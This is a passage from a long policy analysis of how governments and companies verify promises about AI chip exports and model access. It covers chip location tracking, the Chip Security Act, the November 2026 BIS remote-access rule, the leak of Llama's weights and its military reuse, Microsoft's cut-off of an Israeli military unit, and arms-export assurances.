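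A medium rating for both methods therefore seems about right. They would stop a careless front company, such as the supposed real estate business in Tampa, more reliably than a patient one with real offices and plausible owners. Later visits could help if the inspector also asked who pays for the electricity, who employs the technicians and who holds the lease, since forging consistent answers to all three questions takes more work than forging one certificate.

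### What the chip computes

A seller can check whether a customer's stated use for the chips fits its normal business. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug companies have good reasons to want AI chips, so this check might well have found nothing suspicious.

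If the chips belong to a cloud provider, an auditor can measure how much computing each customer bought. The calculation is simple:

operations = peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at half capacity for 30 days. That comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. An auditor can check the provider's usage logs against its bills, and perhaps against the data center's power consumption.

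The total amount of computing a customer used doesn't show whether the customer was forecasting the weather or designing a missile. Measuring it helps enforce a limit on quantity, such as a cap on what a foreign provider may sell to certain customers, but not a promise about purpose. A customer can also stay below a limit by splitting work among several providers, unless the providers share information. Some of the most dangerous uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing.

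A company that runs its own chips has no cloud provider to audit. An inspector could ask to see its programs and data, but few companies would show an American official their trade secrets, and a company could run a harmless program during the visit. The Canadian judges in *Suresh* distinguished torture, which is hidden, from execution, which is not, and computing is hidden in the same way as torture. American law has not required much of this checking. As of July 2026, export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although BIS could restrict it through the conditions of a chip license.

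### Nvidia's software

Nvidia has already built a version of the delay-based check. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, citing Reuters, reports that the software uses security features inside the chips and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate roughly which country a chip is in. Nvidia announced the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It was meant mainly to help customers monitor the performance of large numbers of chips, and installing it was optional.

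An optional tool does little against smugglers, who will not install it. But on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to adopt the software (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and the software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement could catch a cloud company that buys chips and sends them to China, but not a smuggler who buys through a server builder or reseller and does not claim to be a cloud company.

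Nvidia's control of the servers also creates a conflict of interest, because a seller may not want to catch a large customer breaking the rules. CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the landmarks and receive the reports, and that a single body remain responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands.

### The Chip Security Act

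Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably detect diversion.

The bill would allow "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of requiring every chip to answer a timed signal, according to the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Commerce would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound, because a company that knows the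 date of a visit can fill the gaps in its racks beforehand, and the sampling calculation above works only if the owner cannot predict which chips the inspector will choose.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But researchers had already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is now making customers install something similar. "Untested" is still partly fair, since no regulator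 has tried the method against smugglers on a large scale.

Avellar and Grunewald think it could realistically take about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years for tracking of this kind. That paper also expresses doubt that the H100 is secure enough to stop an owner from reinstalling older built-in software, which could remove a location feature. Some improvements may therefore have to wait for new chips.

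In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They were still considering this in mid-November. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures on December 3. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of December 5, Congress had not passed the defense bill, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

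### Backdoors and buyers' trust

At the end of July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported the meeting a few days later, when a senior US official confirmed that Washington was exploring location tracking. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, which would let an outsider secretly disable or enter them, and argued that both were bad ideas.

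Supporters of the bill answer that a location check needs neither. The chip only signs a number, and the check shows how far the chip might be from the landmark, not what it is computing. *The Chip Security Act*, by the American advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, adds that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker. It provides that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, but this does not necessarily forbid one.

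A foreign government might accept a timer and still fear, with some reason, that Washington will later use the same channel to turn off its data centers. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have a license to operate, verified before the chip could connect. IAPS described location checks as a possible basis for disabling or slowing chips in forbidden places. Any new software that communicates with the outside world can also contain mistakes that hackers exploit, which is a good reason to keep it simple and let independent experts examine it.

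Industry groups and Nvidia worry that customers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. When Transformer examined this argument in 2025, Huawei was far behind in quality and scale, which limited the danger. The bill's supporters argue that tracking would help American sales, because BIS could approve exports to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

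Beijing's complaints are poor evidence of a backdoor. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported Beijing's reaction to the July move to add the three bills to the defense bill. China's government would have reason to object to a location check even if it had no security flaw, because the check would expose chips that Chinese companies were not supposed to have.

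Technical controls can't replace enforcement by institutions, a possibility that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* considers. Timing a chip's replies only gives an investigator somewhere to start. BIS failed to put 13 companies on its watch list after its own verification visits went badly, and it could just as easily ignore a list of chips that had stopped replying.

### Is location really the easiest claim to check?

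The ratings support this view, since three of the six location methods rate high and no method for checking the user or the use rates above medium. Location is also easier to verify for physical reasons, because a chip is in only one place at a time and no forged document can make a signal travel faster than light. A contract can change who controls the chip overnight, and the chip's owner can change what it computes within minutes, leaving little for a later visitor to find.

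The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were meant to fake the location of chips, so the record of deception looks worse for location than for a buyer's ownership or intentions. But counting boxes and reading stickers is a weak way to check location. Attestation would probably have exposed the dummies at once, and no comparable test exists for ownership or intentions.

Use may not always be harder to check than control. A cloud provider's bills can show how much computing a customer used even if nobody knows who ultimately owns the provider. Investigators have struggled to establish who owns Megaspeed, a Singapore company, but Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that it rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Who used its chips is therefore better established than who controls the company. A promise about military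 use, however, depends on what those customers computed, which is harder to discover than either.

Knowing where a chip is may also become less useful. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, while Epoch AI put smuggled chips alone at about a third. The chips used remotely can be where the buyer promised to keep them, so even a perfect location check would find nothing wrong.

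## Promises about models and remote access

When Chinese companies rent chips over a network, the promise that matters is about who logs in. AI models raise the same problem and a worse one, because a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

Developers commonly store each number in a model's weights in two bytes. At that size, a model with 13 billion numbers takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick. A model with a trillion takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would send the larger file abroad in about 27 minutes.

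An inspector who asks to see 300 randomly chosen chips may find that some are missing, and a monitor who finds a detainee in his cell at least knows that the receiving state has not sent him on to a third country. But copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so finding it on the right server doesn't show that nobody else has a copy.

Model weights also cannot be recalled, because a company that deletes a model cannot prove that it kept no second copy. By contrast, a company can return a server, and the United States brought O.C.G. back from Guatemala after a judge ordered it to.

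In 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama, a large language model, only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Most of the researchers presumably kept their promises, but one leaked copy was enough to defeat the restriction.

### Three ways a model crosses a border

A developer can publish a model's weights under a license that forbids certain uses. It can place them on servers in a foreign data center and serve customers from there. Or it can keep them on servers in its own country and let foreign customers send requests over the internet.

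| | Published weights | Weights in a foreign data center | Access over a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the weights | Anyone who downloads them | The developer, and anyone at the site who manages to copy them | The developer and its own cloud provider |
| What the developer can see | Nothing after the download | Requests to the model, if it runs the service, but not necessarily a theft | Accounts, payments and, unless it has promised not to look, the requests |
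| What it can stop | Nothing directly, though it can sue | The service, but not a stolen copy | Any customer's access, immediately |
| What a banned user keeps | The model | Past answers, or the model if somebody stole it | Past answers |

The middle arrangement depends most on engineering. A developer might choose it to give nearby customers faster replies, or because a government wants its citizens' data to stay in the country. The data center's staff then have physical access to the machines that hold the weights, and the local government can give the staff orders.

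Two precautions reduce the developer's need to trust such promises. The first is to encrypt the weights so that they are readable only inside the processor, and to send the key only after the chip has proved its identity by attestation. The developer can then shut the model down remotely by withholding the key the next time the server restarts. The second is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 1 megabyte per second, which is enough for more than 100,000 words of replies, copying out the 2-terabyte file of weights would take 23 days.

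Someone can avoid the limit on data transfer speed by carrying out a disk, and someone who extracts a chip's secret key may be able to get around the encryption. But with either safeguard, the operator has much less opportunity to break its promise than users of a published model have to break theirs.

### Meta's terms and the Chinese army

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a military chatbot from Llama. Six researchers from three institutions had described it in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. The researchers took an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters, trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. They meant it to gather and process intelligence and help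 with operational decisions.

Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, had separately described using Llama 2 to develop strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, warfare and espionage. A Meta executive told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized, and the company added that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Meta may have been right that the harm was limited, since the training set was small and the researchers did not explain how they had measured ChatBIT's performance or say whether the army was using it. But limited harm would not make the terms a better safeguard.

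Meta's ban was specific, so a breach was easy to recognize once somebody reported it, but Meta had no other way of finding out. The researchers revealed the breach themselves by publishing papers, and a military laboratory that kept its work secret would probably have escaped notice. The remedy was just as weak. The Llama 2 license allows Meta to end the agreement if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete the model, but disputes go to courts in California, which have little power over the PLA.

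Days after the Reuters report, Meta said that American national security agencies and defense contractors could use Llama. A licensor is free to make exceptions, but from then on the ban on military use applied to some users and not others.

By 2026 the Chinese army had less reason to want Llama. The best models with published weights are now Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American ones. In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen of the army's tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. Even if the army obeyed Meta's terms perfectly, it would still have access to a capable model.

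License terms have some effect on a company with lawyers, assets and American customers, because it has something to lose in a California court. They deserve almost no weight as an assurance against use by a foreign army or intelligence service.

### What Microsoft could not see

A company that runs a service on its own computers can do much more than Meta could, but it may still not know what a customer is doing. Israel's Ministry of Defense was a customer of Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI tools. The ministry had accepted Microsoft's terms of service, which prohibit storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025).

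Microsoft looked into the military's use of its technology before the case became public. In May 2025, after employees and outsiders raised concerns about the war in Gaza, it announced that it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or its AI tools to harm people there. It had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. But it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

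On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications for intelligence, was using Microsoft Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper investigated with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on interviews with people from the company and from Israeli military intelligence.

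Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft announced the first results on September 25. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's vice chair and president Brad Smith (2025) explained that the company does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between employees. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

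The records confirmed part of the story. According to Smith's message, quoted in Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, they showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Microsoft had these records all along, and an intelligence unit storing enormous quantities of data in a foreign country is a fairly obvious reason to ask questions. Microsoft's commitments prevented it from listening to the calls, but it could still have asked its customer what the storage was for.

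Microsoft then "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. It kept doing business with the ministry and said its work protecting Israel's cybersecurity would continue.

By then Unit 8200 had probably removed the calls. It seems to have taken the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to extracts from the Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials told local media much the same, saying that the unit had expected the move, had backed up the data first and had suffered no damage to its operations. The officials had an interest in playing down the loss, but the Guardian's sources had no such motive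 and described the same quick removal.

Seven weeks passed between the article and the cut-off. Microsoft had good reasons to investigate before it acted against a customer, but a public investigation gives the customer time to move its data. Microsoft could have frozen the storage in August during the investigation, as a bank freezes a suspicious account, though a mistaken freeze would have cut an ally's military off from its own data in wartime.

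Israel is an American ally, and nobody accused Microsoft of breaking export law. The case is useful because it tests a contractual promise against a determined state customer on a well-resourced company's own machines. Once Microsoft decided to enforce its terms, it could do so within hours. But the customer's use was revealed by insiders who were willing to talk to journalists, and a buyer in a country without a free press is much less likely to have such insiders.

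Cloud providers deliberately leave some activity unmonitored because customers want privacy. A provider that read everyone's files would catch more broken promises, but hospitals, banks and foreign governments would refuse to use it. An AI company that sells access to its own model can monitor use more easily, because every request passes through software it runs, and automatic filters can flag suspicious ones. If it promises a customer not to keep or read the requests, it gives up some of that advantage.

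### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until recently, American export law addressed remote access even less than Microsoft's terms did. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that needed a license to buy an advanced chip could therefore rent remote access to the same chip in Malaysia without one.

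BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide certain companies with more than 12,000,000 units of computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP). The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

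Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a license, even if they took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule still applies when the chips are part of a mostly foreign-made system, because the usual exemption for products with little American content is not available.

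Putting the duty on the operator is an improvement. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, the exporter certifies who will have remote access, although the exporter does not control the data center. An operator decides who can log in and has the customer's contract, payments and usage records, so it can keep the promise and notice when somebody breaks it.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily seize chips in another country, so it is threatening to withhold future ones. The threat should work on a growing cloud company that wants every new generation of Nvidia hardware. An operator that already has all the chips it needs, or one set up to serve a single Chinese customer, has less reason to worry. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes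 "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, so some operators may dispute that they needed a license.

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Commerce also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. Unlike the ordinary buyer's form, this gives governments a reason to care whether their companies keep promises.

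One broad exemption covers commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same danger. But they run on the same kinds of chips as other AI work, so an operator has to know what the customer is computing to apply the exemption correctly. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model. An operator that monitored how the chips communicate or draw power might notice the change.

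BIS (2026) announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS, whose staff lost track of 23 verification visits, will still have to enforce it.

### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The South China Morning Post reports the same figure from the research firm Bernstein. The threshold in H200s is therefore:

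12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is 95 servers with eight chips each, which would cost a little over $20 million at the price per server in the Thai order. Fewer than half as many of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would reach the limit.

A customer that stays just below the limit can still do a lot of computing. Each H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training, so 757 of them running at half capacity for a year perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. The newest models take far more, so the limit constrains a company that wants to train one at a single site.

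The limit applies to each data center, not to each customer. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting from several sites that are not linked. The table assumes each site serves no other Chinese customers.

| Arrangement | H200s available to the customer | License needed? |
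| --- | --- | --- |
| One data center with 758 chips | 758 | Yes |
| One data center with 757 chips | 757 | No |
| Ten linked data centers with 757 chips each | 7,570 | Yes |
| Ten unlinked data centers with 757 chips each | 7,570 | Apparently not |

How useful the last arrangement is depends on the work. Chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, which they do badly when spread across ten sites without a fast connection. If the operators built such a connection, the sites would probably count as linked. So the rule should make it hard to train a very large model by splitting the chips across sites.

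Running a finished model is easier to split across sites than a large training run, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. Splitting adds little more than some administration for the customer. Ten separate sites can also handle ten smaller training runs, or the many experiments that developers do before a large one. BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and the limit is much easier to avoid when they only want to run them.

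An operator that divides its own business into unlinked pieces to stay under the limit would be taking a risk, since it knows the total. Ten unrelated operators, however, would each know only about their own 757 chips. A capacity audit of any one of them would find nothing wrong, and only someone who could add up all ten sets of records would see the pattern. Requiring operators to report every Chinese customer to BIS, however small, would let BIS do this, but it would also create a lot of paperwork about harmless customers.

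A Chinese company might also rent through several intermediaries in Singapore or Dubai, each of which looks like an independent local business. The rule covers indirect access, so this would be illegal if the operator knew or deliberately avoided finding out. But the operator faces the same problem as a chip seller who receives plausible ownership papers. An intermediary can also sublet capacity after it has passed the check.

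BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity. Industry will probably ask for looser limits. The simplest way to keep customers from avoiding the threshold by splitting capacity among providers would be to count each customer's total across all of them, but operators would reasonably object that they can't know that total.

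### No separate control on weights

The same rule formally removes the only American export control written specifically for model weights. BIS introduced the control in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Rule and never enforced it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it would have required a license to export to any country the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. At half capacity, 757 H200s would need more than eight years to perform that many operations.

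BIS's old *AI Diffusion Rule* also listed it as a red flag when cloud companies helped certain foreign customers train such models, because the weights, "due to their digital nature", might end up in a country for which a license was required. BIS thus recognized that a promise about where training happens gives little assurance about where the trained model goes.

Removing the control makes less difference than it seems to, because it never applied to published weights like Llama's, and developers of private models already have a strong commercial reason to guard them. BIS's general restrictions, such as those on blacklisted companies, can still apply to private weights. The gap is more serious when a developer wants to place its weights abroad, because commercial pressure then favors exporting them over guarding them. BIS can attach conditions to a license for the chips in the data center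 abroad, but without a license requirement for the weights themselves, it has no routine occasion to ask how the developer will protect them.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can stop access to a model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode as part of what has become a licensing system in practice. BIS was not enforcing the weights control in June, so repealing it in November probably does not remove this power.

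Anthropic could obey the order to withdraw the two models because it had kept the weights to itself. If it had published them, it could have removed them from its own website but not deleted other people's copies. If it had served the models from foreign data centers, it could have stopped its own service but would have had to trust that nobody at those sites had a copy.

The episode is evidence about the power to revoke access, but not about how well anyone detects misuse. The government's order was also the easiest kind to enforce, because the supplier was a domestic company within reach of American courts and no foreign buyer had to cooperate.

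Withdrawal also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong, so a supplier will hesitate to use it over one suspected breach. Closing a single account avoids this, but a banned customer can return under another name unless the supplier checks identities well. In either case, users keep the answers they already have, and a competitor that has collected enough of them can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

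After those nineteen days, a foreign government that builds its services on an American model knows that Washington can switch the model off, for reasons that may have nothing to do with that government's conduct. The risk of losing access makes its promises more credible, but also gives it a reason to prefer models with published weights, which no supplier can take back.

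## Whether the sending government looks for breaches and acts on them

A buyer that fears losing its supply of chips has a reason to keep its promise, but only if it expects the government that approved the sale to notice a breach and react. That government may prefer not to know about breaches. Human rights groups made this argument about governments that transfer detainees, and Sweden's silence about its ambassador's first report on Agiza supports it. Weapons exports are a better test, because a government may sell arms to the same army for years while reports of breaches accumulate. A British court has also ruled on how thoroughly ministers must look for breaches.

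### The question that officials stopped asking

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen. Britain was selling weapons to Saudi Arabia. British rules required ministers to refuse an export license if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods in a serious violation of international humanitarian law (IHL), which protects civilians in war. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, asked the courts to stop the sales. It lost in the High Court in 2017 and appealed.

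The Court of Appeal's *Campaign Against Arms Trade v Secretary of State for International Trade* (2019) describes some of the strikes. In August 2016 a coalition aircraft bombed a car beside the emergency department of Abs hospital, and investigators found a fragment of a guided bomb that the judges identified as British-supplied. That October two guided bombs hit a funeral hall in Sana'a where about 1,000 people had gathered. The UN counted 132 dead and 695 injured.

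British officials followed these reports closely. The Ministry of Defence kept a list of incidents called the Tracker, and in 2016 it checked 119 allegations from a UN panel and added 39 of them. The first version of the Tracker had a box for each incident headed "IHL breach?", which nobody ever filled in and officials later deleted. The judges inferred, partly from evidence they heard in secret, that the government had decided in early 2016 not to assess whether past strikes were unlawful, though no document explained why.

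The government relied on its close relationship with the Saudis. It trained their forces, helped them set up a team to investigate incidents, and gave weight to senior officials' statements that the Saudis took the law seriously. Its lawyer said that an exporting state is not a court and often lacks the buyer's information about a strike. He called a duty to judge past strikes "vague and impractical", arguing that nobody could say how many incidents ministers must judge or by what standard of proof.

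These difficulties are real, but in June 2019 the judges ruled against the government. They reasoned that it could not claim to know more about the strikes than the UN and also claim that it was in no position to judge them. Officials might fail to reach an answer in some cases, but "at least the attempt had to be made". The judges asked how a minister could tell whether British training or Saudi assurances were having any effect without a view of past strikes. Continued violations despite the training and assurances would bear on whether Saudi Arabia meant to keep its commitments and was able to.

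The judges called the officials' analysis "rigorous and robust". A government can evidently monitor a buyer carefully and skilfully without asking the one question whose answer might oblige it to stop selling. BIS could do the same by reading a chip buyer's inventory reports without ever reconciling them.

The ruling did not suspend any licenses, but ministers had to reconsider their decisions (Court of Appeal, *Press Summary*, 2019). They undertook to grant no new licenses for use in Yemen in the meantime, then admitted that officials had granted a few by mistake. In July 2020 Liz Truss, then the trade secretary, told Parliament that officials had assessed the credible allegations and counted every possible violation as a violation. She concluded that these were "isolated incidents" that formed no pattern, and licensing resumed.

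CAAT challenged that decision too. The High Court dismissed the claim in June 2023, according to Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down judgment* (2023), and the group did not appeal. The two rulings oblige ministers to look at the buyer's record but leave them a lot of freedom in what they conclude. Judges decided for themselves whether the risk was real when Britain wanted to deport Abu Qatada, but in an arms case they ask only whether the minister's view was irrational, which is a much easier test for a government to pass. The 2019 ruling still had some effect, because Truss had to publicly defend a conclusion about past strikes, which her predecessors had avoided reaching.

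### Seven assurances, all accepted

The United States wrote a similar duty into policy in February 2024, when President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20. It required countries receiving American weapons to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would use the weapons in line with the law of war and not arbitrarily obstruct American humanitarian aid. Countries at war had until late March to provide them. Israel, which was fighting in Gaza, gave its assurance that month in a letter from its defense minister, Yoav Gallant.

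In May 2024 the State Department reported to Congress on seven countries in armed conflict: Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine. It accepted the assurances of all seven. The department found it "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with the law of war or with best practice for protecting civilians. But it said it lacked the information to tie American weapons to particular strikes, and that Israel had not shared everything it knew. It also concluded that Israel was not then restricting American aid.

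Senator Chris Van Hollen, whose proposed legislation had led to the memorandum, complained that the administration had avoided the hard questions. Stacy Gilbert, a State Department official who had worked on the report, resigned over it. She said the department had taken the drafting away from its specialists and that the report's conclusion about aid was wrong.

The administration's defense was that Israel had opened its own investigations and was fighting an enemy that hid among civilians. Both points bear on whether a particular strike was lawful, but neither is a reason to trust a buyer's promise to obey certain rules when the government accepting the promise thinks the buyer has probably been breaking them. The State Department did at least examine past conduct, as the British judges had required, but it resolved its uncertainty in the buyer's favor, the opposite of what the Strasbourg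 court requires.

That same month Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because he opposed a planned Israeli assault on Rafah. The United States could therefore withhold weapons when its president wanted to, and he did so without relying on the assurance.

The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. Older laws against arming abusive forces remained, but the State Department no longer had to collect these assurances or report on them. Courts in the detainee cases worried that a promise could lose its value if the government that gave it fell, and the same can happen when the government that received it changes.

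### An approved company with an empty office

Under the January 2026 rule, BIS decides case by case which companies in China may receive Nvidia's H200 chips. It approved one of them, New Matrix, to build H200s into servers. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish version of their New York Times report, found that the company was 17 months old and that its registered address was a bare concrete shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging in place of lights. The building's directory did not list the company.

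Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the newspaper's other findings. Corporate records connect two of New Matrix's main owners to companies linked with Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The newspaper had reported in September that another approved company, Maginfra, seemed not to be using its office. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a blacklisted server maker. Other approved companies have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

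An order that doesn't fit the buyer's business is one of BIS's red flags, and a company with no visible staff that wants to assemble AI servers surely raises it. An empty office doesn't prove that anybody has diverted a chip, because a young company may register at one address and work at another. Nobody has published how many chips New Matrix may handle. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, said she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing "the due diligence needed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

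The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of the three said that in some cases he told staff to approve sales over the objections of other departments, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The sources are anonymous, and an agency head is entitled to overrule colleagues. But if the account is right, other officials saw problems before the sales went ahead, and the person responsible for policing the buyers' promises was also pushing the sales through.

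Washington also earns money from each sale through the 25 percent duty on H200s bound for China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per chip, which would make the duty about $6,750. No published evidence shows that this money influenced a decision, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. Britain had no such reason to deport Abu Qatada, which cost it a good deal of money.

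### How few chips arrived

The government's best defense is that hardly any of these chips have reached Chinese users. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July about ten Chinese firms, including Tencent and ByteDance, had approval, but Kessler called the number shipped "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended that month (AiSeek, *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips*, 2026).

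By November BIS had cleared roughly two dozen firms. Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business each had permission for tens of thousands of chips, though none had reached its quota. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing held back import approvals. That is more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. If the US government collected the duty on all of them at the price above, it has received about $4 billion. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed chips of this generation to China.

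BIS says it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and points out that it imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025 and has hired more than 90 enforcement officers this year. C4ADS found Chinese research institutes with defense ties buying restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, which weakens Nvidia's argument that the Chinese military would be foolish to depend on American technology.

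The low shipment figures are good evidence that the approvals have not already equipped the Chinese army. But they are poor evidence that BIS's screening works, because Chinese officials kept the numbers low. The delay gives BIS a rare chance to look again at New Matrix and Maginfra before Beijing lets more chips in, since it has learned of doubts about some approved companies while a large stock of chips is still outside mainland China. That would be far easier than checking afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verifying how buyers inside China mean to use the chips as "structurally very difficult".

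### The Megaspeed inquiry

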